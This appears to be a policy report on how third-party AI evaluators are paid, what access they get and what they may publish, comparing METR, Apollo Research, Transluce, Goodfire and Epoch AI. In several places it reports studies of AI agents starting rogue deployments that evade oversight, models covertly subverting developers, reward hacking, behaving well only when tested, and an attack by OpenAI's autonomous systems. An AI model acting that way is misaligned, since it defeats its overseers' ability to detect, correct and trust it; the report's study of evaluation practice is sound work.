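An evaluator may be free to publish its findings once the model is released, or it may first have to let the developer review and redact them. The developer may instead publish the evaluator's report, publish its own summary, or keep the findings private. The Future of Life Institute asked developers which of these arrangements they used, and the two that answered each used several.

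OpenAI lets evaluators publish without approval if they tested the released model on their own. They need OpenAI's permission to publish findings from testing done before release. OpenAI sometimes writes its own summary of their findings for the system card, and says it shows evaluators any summary before publishing it. Evaluators can then point out mistakes, but OpenAI decides what the card contains.

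Zhipu selected four of the options. One of these, which OpenAI did not select, was an advance promise to reproduce an independently written report in its model card without redactions. This would protect readers from a selective summary even if the evaluator could not publish elsewhere. But Zhipu did not name its evaluators, so readers can't check whether it has kept such a promise.

The contract excerpts in OpenAI's 2025 account of external testing show how much depends on which version of a model the evaluator used. Under one excerpt, an evaluator may publish its work for research or educational purposes if it meets three conditions:

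- The use is not commercial.
- The publication discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information without written permission.
- OpenAI has reviewed and approved the publication in writing.

Confidential information includes the outputs of any unreleased model and whatever the evaluator discovered by using one. A model counts as unreleased if the public does not have it on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. A finding about the final version may therefore stop being confidential under this clause at launch. A finding about an earlier checkpoint, or a version without the usual safeguards, would remain confidential because the public never gets those versions. But evaluators often need those versions to find out what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

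In another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so an evaluator's terms may differ.

The approval clause does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy gives it more room to object, because a developer and an evaluator can disagree about what a result means, such as whether a model's cheating counts as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would not interfere with METR's conclusions. METR could also freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public.

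METR needed approval even though it was not paid, while Epoch AI kept editorial control when Google paid it. Some of the excerpts use the terms "Supplier" for the evaluator and "Services" for its work, as a contract for paid work might.

Readers can seldom see what a review removed. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, gave an unusually specific account of one case, apparently METR's report on GPT-5. After OpenAI's review, METR left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that the review was reasonable and that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions or tone. His account is believable, although longer extracts would have helped readers judge METR's interpretation. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* describes METR's openness about the legal review as unusual,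 which suggests that other evaluators may work under similar terms without mentioning them.

An evaluation that never leads to a report may leave no public trace. In February 2026, METR said it limits information about an unreleased model, including who built it and when METR will test it, to the researchers directly involved. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to a model, because someone could work out from several such denials which model they do have.

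When an evaluator reviews a developer's own risk report, it may have read a fuller version than the public can. METR (2026) addressed this problem in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed versions dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained how its two reviews differed. It expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the later version. Anthropic still controlled the report, but METR promised to update its review if any changes materially affected its opinions, so Anthropic could not quietly weaken the public version.

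### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is a good test of how far an evaluator that takes no fee can set its own terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast that AI was improving.

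METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It examined means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR ran its own tests and also used public documents, information from the companies and the results of an exercise inside Anthropic to find weaknesses in its defences.

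The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents were not capable enough to make those deployments highly robust against efforts to find and stop them, but METR expected this to change substantially within months. The public report was more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

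None of the companies could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date, and made minor corrections and additions after their comments. This was an improvement for METR, which had previously had to submit some reports to developers for approval. The following month, however, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Companies could also influence the report by leaving the project. If a company left before approving the release of any of its non-public information, METR would not tell the public. METR wrote its private report for each company before asking what it could disclose, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then leave.

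Because companies could leave silently, the list of participants is harder to interpret. xAI is not on it, for example, and readers cannot tell whether it was never invited, declined, or joined and then left. There is no evidence that any company left, but if the one with the worst safeguards had, the remaining companies would have made the industry look safer than it was. The option to leave could also have influenced what METR wrote about the companies that stayed, because METR had a reason not to drive them away.

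Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that the companies had removed a number of interesting details without any note in the report. METR stated that none of these unmarked redactions was important to its conclusions.

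METR also acknowledged that its dependence on strong relationships with companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected only to redactions it considered fairly serious. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

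The omissions are less troubling because a careful author might cut weak, marginal claims anyway. But METR may have applied a higher standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones. It does not say whether it also cut weak claims that made a company look good.

Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback. A legislator, a customer or an employee might reasonably want to know which of the four companies was worst at monitoring its agents, and a company that came last would have a strong reason to improve. METR is also cautious in its general rules for staff. It allows a specific comparison between two models' test results, but discourages sweeping statements about a company and tells staff to base comments on public information. There is a scientific case for caution, because the companies may have disclosed different things, and the most open one could look the worst. But METR gives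 its relationships with the companies as the reason for its decisions here.

METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these compromises. It says the companies gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations, and it calls the project a step towards a method that others could repeat. It also says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Future assessments, it says, need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

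A reader who commented on METR's summary drew a harsher lesson: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This seems right about the balance of power, since METR could not have examined the four companies' internal agents without their cooperation, while each company could have released its next model without METR.

The companies still benefited from taking part. A report by a respected outsider is more persuasive than a company's own assurances, and a company that refuses to join while its rivals accept may have to explain why. That pressure is weaker if a company can leave silently, because it can avoid the embarrassment of a public departure.

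None of these compromises resulted from a fee. METR's financial independence from developers may have made them easier to admit, but it did not give METR the power to refuse them.

METR has since obtained better terms on redactions. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to say whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's six evaluators now working inside Anthropic can also publish their conclusions without a company veto.

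METR could keep companies from withdrawing without the public knowing by announcing the participants when a project begins and reporting any later withdrawal, even if it could not give the reason. But some companies might then refuse to join, and METR would have to decide whether assessing two companies with more accountability was better than assessing four with less.

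## Four evaluators inside OpenAI, compared by payment and terms

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Mowshowitz describes the promise as a response to a similar one by Anthropic. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it also came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

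In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four dealt with the same developer at the same time but have different attitudes to payment, so comparing their agreements gives a rough idea of how much a fee affects an evaluator's terms.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who see only the final version also miss any serious damage a misaligned model could do while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by trying to corrupt its successor. Nor do they see procedures that matter, such as whether the developer's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.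 And a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely affect the developer's decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. It borrows many of its principles from auditing in other high-risk industries and calls them a minimal starting point.

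Testing specific claims makes it harder to write a vague report. An evaluator who asks whether a model is "safe" can always offer partial reassurance. One who tests the claim that training never rewarded a model for evading oversight has to say whether the claim held up, failed or could not be tested. But a developer could offer only claims it can easily defend, so the evaluator also needs some say over which claims to test.

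Doubts about Altman's promise began before the agreements. NPR reports that three employees who had worked on safety said, after OpenAI fired them, that they feared the company was backing away from embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI announced the four pilots on 16 November. It presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a separate set of commitments, and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign of retreat, though he was glad OpenAI was letting in credible evaluators at all.

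### What each evaluator is to do

Apollo is to test four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not give them an incentive to work covertly against their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke them into trying.
- They have not tried during use inside OpenAI.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

The third claim depends on the fourth, since a clean record is weak evidence if a model could have hidden what it was doing. Apollo Research already has some relevant experience, because it has worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming and on how models behave when they are aware of oversight.

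METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It will search for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce plans mainly to review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way success is measured instead of doing the task properly. Its staff can read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, as well as documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. They can also run some of their own tests on the available models.

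Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own software to analyse OpenAI's models and help monitor and debug training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who are to use them to improve safety.

| Evaluator | Fee | In-kind support | Subject | Length | Who sets priorities | Access | Redaction | To be published |
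|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Undisclosed | Tools and computing power | Covert subversion by models | Four months | Four agreed claims; scope now in dispute | Selected models, checkpoints, training and monitoring records, some staff | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Undisclosed | Not specified | Monitoring and debugging training | Not specified | Not specified | Model internals | Confidential information | Findings as the work progresses |
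| METR | None, under its general policy | Agreed resources, not itemised | Misbehaviour in one large training run; monitoring | Not specified | METR, within the selected run and agreed access | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Confidential information | Findings, in a form not specified |
| Transluce | None | Computing power, devices, workspace | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Subject agreed in advance; OpenAI rules on requests for more access | A handful of models, raw chain of thought, selected tests and documents | Intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

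Even the shortest stated period is several times longer than the week or less that many evaluators have had before a release. The four pilots also don't have to finish before a product launch, so the evaluators have time to follow up on an odd result. Six weeks may still be short for Transluce, whose staff must first learn how OpenAI's tests work.

### Who is paid

Transluce says neither it nor its staff are accepting payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and temporary workspace. Transluce could hardly supply these itself, because OpenAI presumably would not let outsiders copy an unreleased model to their own machines.

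METR refuses fees from all developers, so its work at OpenAI is presumably unpaid. No one has disclosed whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Goodfire. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its third-party assessors, and Apollo usually charges, so OpenAI probably pays Apollo. But Apollo might have waived its fee for this pilot because it could set a precedent.

Goodfire's case is less clear. Mowshowitz writes that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which is a reasonable guess, since Goodfire is a private company helping another one debug its training. He also relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire passed up far more money than any evaluation would bring in, but it may still have reason to stay on good terms with a company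 that was willing to pay so much for it.

Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over the company. If Anthropic still holds its shares, one of Goodfire's owners could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Goodfire had announced the investment, so OpenAI evidently knew about it and let Goodfire in anyway.

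### The rules inside OpenAI

OpenAI's common protocols for embedded assessments cover scope, a secure on-site environment, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The evaluators have described how several of these work.

**Scope.** OpenAI gives each evaluator the access that OpenAI thinks the assessment needs. METR can choose what to look for within the selected training run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more, but it can't decide on its own to examine a different run. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI more reason to grant requests, although readers may have trouble judging whether a request was reasonable.

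Transluce first takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate them to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so its members can check whether the public version leaves out something serious. This is a safeguard against executives suppressing a finding. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and Transluce does not describe any outside arbitrator who could overrule it.

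NPR reports that Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unapproved engineer who was worried about a manager's decision therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

Apollo also can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an employee mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

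Requiring attestation is sensible because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. The rule does the most harm when no record exists. If managers agreed in a meeting to ignore a warning and nobody wrote it down, Apollo might have no independent way to establish what happened, and OpenAI would have little reason to attest to it.

Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable when outsiders will see unreleased models, but it also gives OpenAI some say over who assesses it.

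OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods, which could matter here because people who spend four months alongside OpenAI's researchers are obvious candidates for jobs there. A cooling-off period can also stop an evaluator from taking one developer's secrets to another, which protects the developer more than the public.

**Publication.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but an unfavourable finding is not in itself grounds for removal. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Transluce has editorial control over its report and can also say if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. OpenAI's protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure periods", which in computer security give a company time to fix a flaw before the public, including potential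 attackers, learns about it.

These terms are better for evaluators than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required OpenAI's written approval before any publication based on its unreleased models. Transluce takes no fee and Apollo usually charges one, so the improvement does not seem to depend on payment.

Transluce agreed not to publish results related to models that exist only inside OpenAI, a restriction that could matter more than redactions. It will have access to at least one such model, so if its staff found a serious problem, they could tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public. Embedding was supposed to provide information about these very models, because some of the worst risks could arise before release. Transluce does not say whether it could publish the results if OpenAI later released the model.

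### Apollo's complaint and the critics

Eighteen days after OpenAI's announcement, EconoTimes reported Apollo's complaints about its access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

On that reading of the scope, Apollo could address little beyond its first claim, and only for part of a single model's training. Its planned second report would cover OpenAI's tests, the use of models inside the company and whether monitors could detect subversion, but Apollo could probably say little about those from part of one training run.

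OpenAI called Apollo's account a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI had said it would provide models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. OpenAI described Apollo's work as having two stages and listed the access it would give for the first, so the dispute may be about what belongs to each stage. Apollo could also have several kinds of records that all concern one part of one run. Outsiders can't tell which side is describing the agreement more accurately without seeing its text.

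Apollo could complain publicly before publishing any findings because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". If the pilot ends without a firm conclusion, readers will at least know that Apollo thought it had too little access to reach one. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, also warned in EconoTimes that the limits could prevent a definitive result.

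Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, criticised all four pilots when OpenAI announced them. She told NPR that the evaluators had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. She also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

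Slack access is a good test of what "employee-like" means. Most employees of a large company can't see every model or training record, but they can usually ask a colleague a question and read what other teams are discussing. An evaluator who can't do this has to know what to request. OpenAI could reasonably keep some channels closed because its messages include personal matters, legal advice and product plans that have nothing to do with safety, but that is a weaker reason to close all of them.

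OpenAI defended itself publicly in more general terms, telling NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance for frontier models, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

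Ahmad may well be right that the access is deep compared with earlier outside testing. Transluce says its pilot will include access to internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had, but that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Both points apply to all four pilots, which go further than most testing before release but do not fulfil Altman's promise.

Korbak thinks embedded auditing can work only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". His objection is to the limited scope more than the payment, since it would also apply to Transluce, which is doing a specific job for free. An evaluator with a defined task can investigate it thoroughly and still miss a problem elsewhere in the company.

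### Do the terms follow payment?

The four agreements give little sign that OpenAI either rewards evaluators for taking its money or gives unpaid ones more freedom. Transluce takes no fee, and it has the shortest stated pilot and is banned from publishing results about internal-only models. METR also takes no fee, but it can set its own priorities within its assigned training run. Apollo, which usually charges, has the longest stated pilot and plans two public reports, but it is the evaluator now complaining about its access.

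OpenAI controls what all four evaluators can access, and a fee would not change that. It decides whether Transluce may see more and which employees Apollo may speak to freely, and none of the four can inspect the company's internal systems at will.

Anthropic says it has given a METR team access similar to an employee's, while OpenAI's agreement confines METR's first assessment to a single training run. METR has the same policy on fees at both companies, so the difference in access probably comes from the developers. It could also come from timing, since METR had published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports before its team got this access, and OpenAI describes its pilots as a first phase.

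The comparison among the four evaluators at OpenAI is weaker, because it is not public whether Apollo and Goodfire were paid. The public terms also come from separate announcements, some more detailed than others. Apollo might have accepted a ban like Transluce's without mentioning it, although its plan to report on the use of models inside OpenAI suggests it did not.

Goodfire is the hardest to compare because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers. A developer has an ordinary commercial reason to pay for help with debugging. If Goodfire turned out to be paid and to publish less than the others, the nature of its work would explain both, though critics might conclude that OpenAI had bought its silence.

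OpenAI also chose all four groups, and all four accepted its terms. An evaluator that insisted on reading Slack or on publishing results about unreleased models might have declined or never been invited. The agreements therefore show what these evaluators were willing to accept, which may be worse than the terms a more stubborn evaluator would demand.

Transluce is also under some pressure to keep OpenAI's goodwill. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. The pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks, so Transluce may be writing its report while it negotiates the next stage. Bak-Coleman objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, can't address the use of future access to influence current evaluations.

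Apollo's complaint suggests that the pressure has limits. Less than three weeks into a four-month arrangement with the developer it has tested most often, Apollo criticised that developer in public. It may have judged that a weak pilot would hurt its reputation more than a quarrel would hurt its access.

The pilots could still provide a fairer test of whether payment affects evaluations. METR, which refuses fees, and Apollo, which usually charges them, are both looking for signs that training has made OpenAI's models misbehave. If OpenAI gave both groups the same records from the same run, and Apollo disclosed whether it was paid, readers could compare their interpretations.

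## What must be disclosed, and whether payment rules out independence

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some ways and not in others. Four kinds of independence matter most for a published evaluation:

- Financial independence means that the evaluator does not rely on the developer for income.
- Organisational independence means that the developer does not own, govern or staff the evaluator.
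- Editorial independence means that the evaluator decides what its report says and concludes.
- Methodological independence means that the evaluator chooses its own tests and decides what counts as passing them.

A fee directly affects only financial independence, and a small fee may barely affect that. Epoch AI kept editorial independence when Google paid it, while METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish an unpaid evaluation. The outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments had limited methodological independence whether or not OpenAI paid them, because OpenAI designed the experiments. OpenAI has no known stake in Transluce, but it can screen the staff Transluce sends to its pilot.

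Evaluators may also lack independence from one another. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Such ties are common in a small field and needn't compromise anyone. But two evaluators that share advisers and funders may overlook the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators without such ties.

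### What the standards say about fees

None of the main standards clearly bars an evaluator from charging an ordinary fixed fee. They differ mostly in how much the evaluator must disclose.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard has the most detailed rules. The forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules for judging their own independence, as many professions do, but outsiders have reason to read them critically.

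Under AEF-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, an evaluator's pay must not depend on its results, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The developer must also not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. An ordinary fee is compatible with these rules, but a very large client might have a kind of financial control because the evaluator couldn't afford to lose it.

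Under AEF-1, evaluators should also be free to define their own metrics and criteria for success. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access" to assess the subject of the evaluation. An unpaid evaluator could fail these conditions while a paid one met them.

Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules have serious gaps. The rule on control covers only the developer under test, so it would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it, but could still carry out the assessment. Two American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing drug company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

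Another gap is past consulting, which the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment does not cover. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor on GPT-4o's system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. His consulting may not have affected the report, but many readers would want to know about it.

AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broader than its checklist, so a conscientious evaluator would mention such ties anyway, as METR did with its evaluator's job talks at Anthropic. The gaps in the checklist matter more when an evaluator discloses only what the checklist covers.

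AEF-1 is voluntary. Transluce has promised to report on its OpenAI pilot under the standard, and a developer and an evaluator could also write its conditions into their contract.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has more legal weight. Developers who sign it commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose large-scale risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, which is law. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

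Under the code, the developer appoints the evaluator and would normally expect to pay for the work, so a fee presumably doesn't disqualify anyone. How much financial dependence an "independent" evaluator can have is less clear. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence. If the AI Office disqualified every evaluator that charged developers, few would be left, and developers could more easily claim the exemption for failing to find one.

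Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for audits than AEF-1. They would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, keep audits separate from consulting and avoid relying on any one client for a large share of their revenue. Other professions often cap that share at 10% or 15%. An evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least ten clients to stay within a 10% limit, or seven to stay within 15%. Few frontier developers commission outside tests, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit. FAR.AI's cap is much stricter because it applies to all for-profit developers combined.

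They also think these rules would not be enough, and want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that do not make auditors depend on the companies they audit. The paper is not binding, and developers still usually choose their evaluators and pay any fee directly.

The remaining two documents have no rules about fees. The Frontier Model Forum calls for "independence of judgment" and "sustainable funding models" but does not say who should pay or what evaluators should disclose. It describes practices its members use or have considered, without requiring any of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, whose government institutes work on testing AI. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives technical advice on running automatically graded tests and does not discuss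 payment or conflicts of interest.

| Document | Ordinary fee | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Allowed; the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence | Only those who agree to follow it |
| EU code of practice | Presumably allowed if the evaluator remains independent | Developers who sign it |
| Brundage and colleagues | Allowed with disclosure and limits on dependence, though they want alternatives | No |
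| Frontier Model Forum | No rule | No |
| International Network | Not mentioned | No |

METR's refusal of all fees is therefore stricter than any of these documents requires. Under most of them, FAR.AI and Apollo Research can charge developers and still call themselves independent, provided no single client becomes too important.

### FrontierMath and the cost of secrecy

The best-known dispute over undisclosed funding in AI evaluation concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, unpublished math problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and the best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

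OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and their solutions, but early versions of Epoch AI's paper on the benchmark did not mention OpenAI. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support on the day of the o3 announcement. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about the support.

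Because of the secrecy, readers who saw the 25% score did not know that OpenAI had privileged access to the test, and some of the mathematicians did not know they were writing problems for OpenAI. Had they known, some might have refused or asked for more money. Late disclosure can help readers reinterpret a score, but by then contributors can no longer refuse to take part.

Epoch AI's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access until around o3's launch. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its leaders, explained this on LessWrong and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It had told only some of them that an AI company was providing money, and it had not named the company. OpenAI's agreement not to train its models on the problems was only verbal.

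Epoch AI then published a fuller account of who owned the problems and who could see them. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much better on the other problems than on those 50, that would suggest OpenAI had trained it on the answers.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have given its version more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But readers who had just learned about a secret contract had reason to doubt such innocent explanations.

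The fee was probably the least troubling part of the arrangement. There would have been much less to object to if OpenAI had paid openly for a benchmark whose answers it couldn't see, while secret access to the answers would have raised the same doubts about its score even if it had paid nothing.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose any research sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. It says it prefers projects that it can publish with full editorial independence. Its public list of clients may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

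Epoch AI's website gives the exact size of most large donations, including $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not what any client paid, so readers can't work out what share of its income comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI also discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, which gives it a small stake in the industry's success even when no one has commissioned the test.

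### Is disclosure enough?

Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it does not tell them by how much. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious hidden problem. An evaluator then tests the model and finds nothing. How reassured the reader should be depends on how often the evaluator would miss such a problem or play it down. If the evaluator never raises false alarms, the chance that the model has the problem after a clean report is

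*rm* / (*rm* + 1 − *r*)

where *r* is the original chance of a problem and *m* is the chance that the evaluator would fail to report it. The values here are invented.

| Evaluator | Chance of failing to report a real problem (*m*) | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 5% |
| Somewhat lenient | 40% | 9% |
| Very lenient | 80% | 17% |

A reader who learns that the developer paid a fee might suspect that the evaluator is lenient, but can't tell whether the remaining risk is still 5% or is instead 9% or 17%. Nobody has measured how much a fee changes *m* for AI evaluators, so readers have to guess. Some will ignore the fee and trust a weak report, while others will dismiss a good report because of it.

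How much readers discount a paid evaluation should also depend on what it found. If Apollo tells a paying client that the client's model is dangerous, the fee makes the warning more believable, because Apollo had a financial reason to soften it. If a rival of that client partly owned Apollo, the warning would be less believable, because Apollo would have a financial reason to exaggerate it. A disclosure is therefore much more useful if it also covers ties to competitors.

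Some evidence suggests that people are bad at adjusting for disclosed conflicts of interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran an experiment in which volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the volunteers guessed too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The effect could be smaller for AI evaluations, since professional readers may adjust better and careful evaluators have reputations to protect. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that disclosing funding is enough to solve the problem.

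Disclosing payment also doesn't stop developers from choosing their evaluators. If a developer picked the most lenient of five evaluators, full disclosure of that evaluator's fee would not tell readers about the other four. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rely entirely on developers' own tests or on assessors that developers select. "Entirely" is a little strong, since METR has tested Chinese models without their developers' involvement, but the criticism is fair for most tests of unreleased models. The federation proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding.

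Disclosure is still useful. If OpenAI's role in FrontierMath had been public from the start, mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers of the o3 announcement could have immediately asked about access to the answers. Disclosure also takes little effort, and it discourages arrangements that people would be embarrassed to explain. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays.

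Technical disclosure can be more useful than financial disclosure because it gives other specialists something to check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and whether the model's safeguards were on. It also advises them to keep the questions used to adjust the test separate from those used for the final score. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could make a model look less capable by giving up early on finding the right prompt. A full record of its attempts would help expose this, and would clear an honest evaluator of suspicion. But the logs of an unreleased model are often confidential, so readers may have to rely on the funding statement.

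### What to check, using Epoch AI's test of Deep Think

Epoch AI's evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a good practice case for readers because a developer openly paid for it.

| What a reader needs to know | Epoch AI's test of Deep Think |
|---|---|
| Who paid | Google |
| How much, and what share of the evaluator's income | Not listed on Epoch AI's funding page |
| Other business with the developer | Google DeepMind hired Epoch AI again in 2026, to test its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath |
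| Business with competitors | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath; xAI also commissioned evaluations |
| Who chose the subject | Google commissioned a test of mathematical ability |
| What access the testers had | The public Gemini app |
| Who controlled the report's conclusions | Epoch AI |
| Whether Google could have prevented publication | Unclear |
| Whether others can repeat the test | Only in part, because most FrontierMath problems are private |

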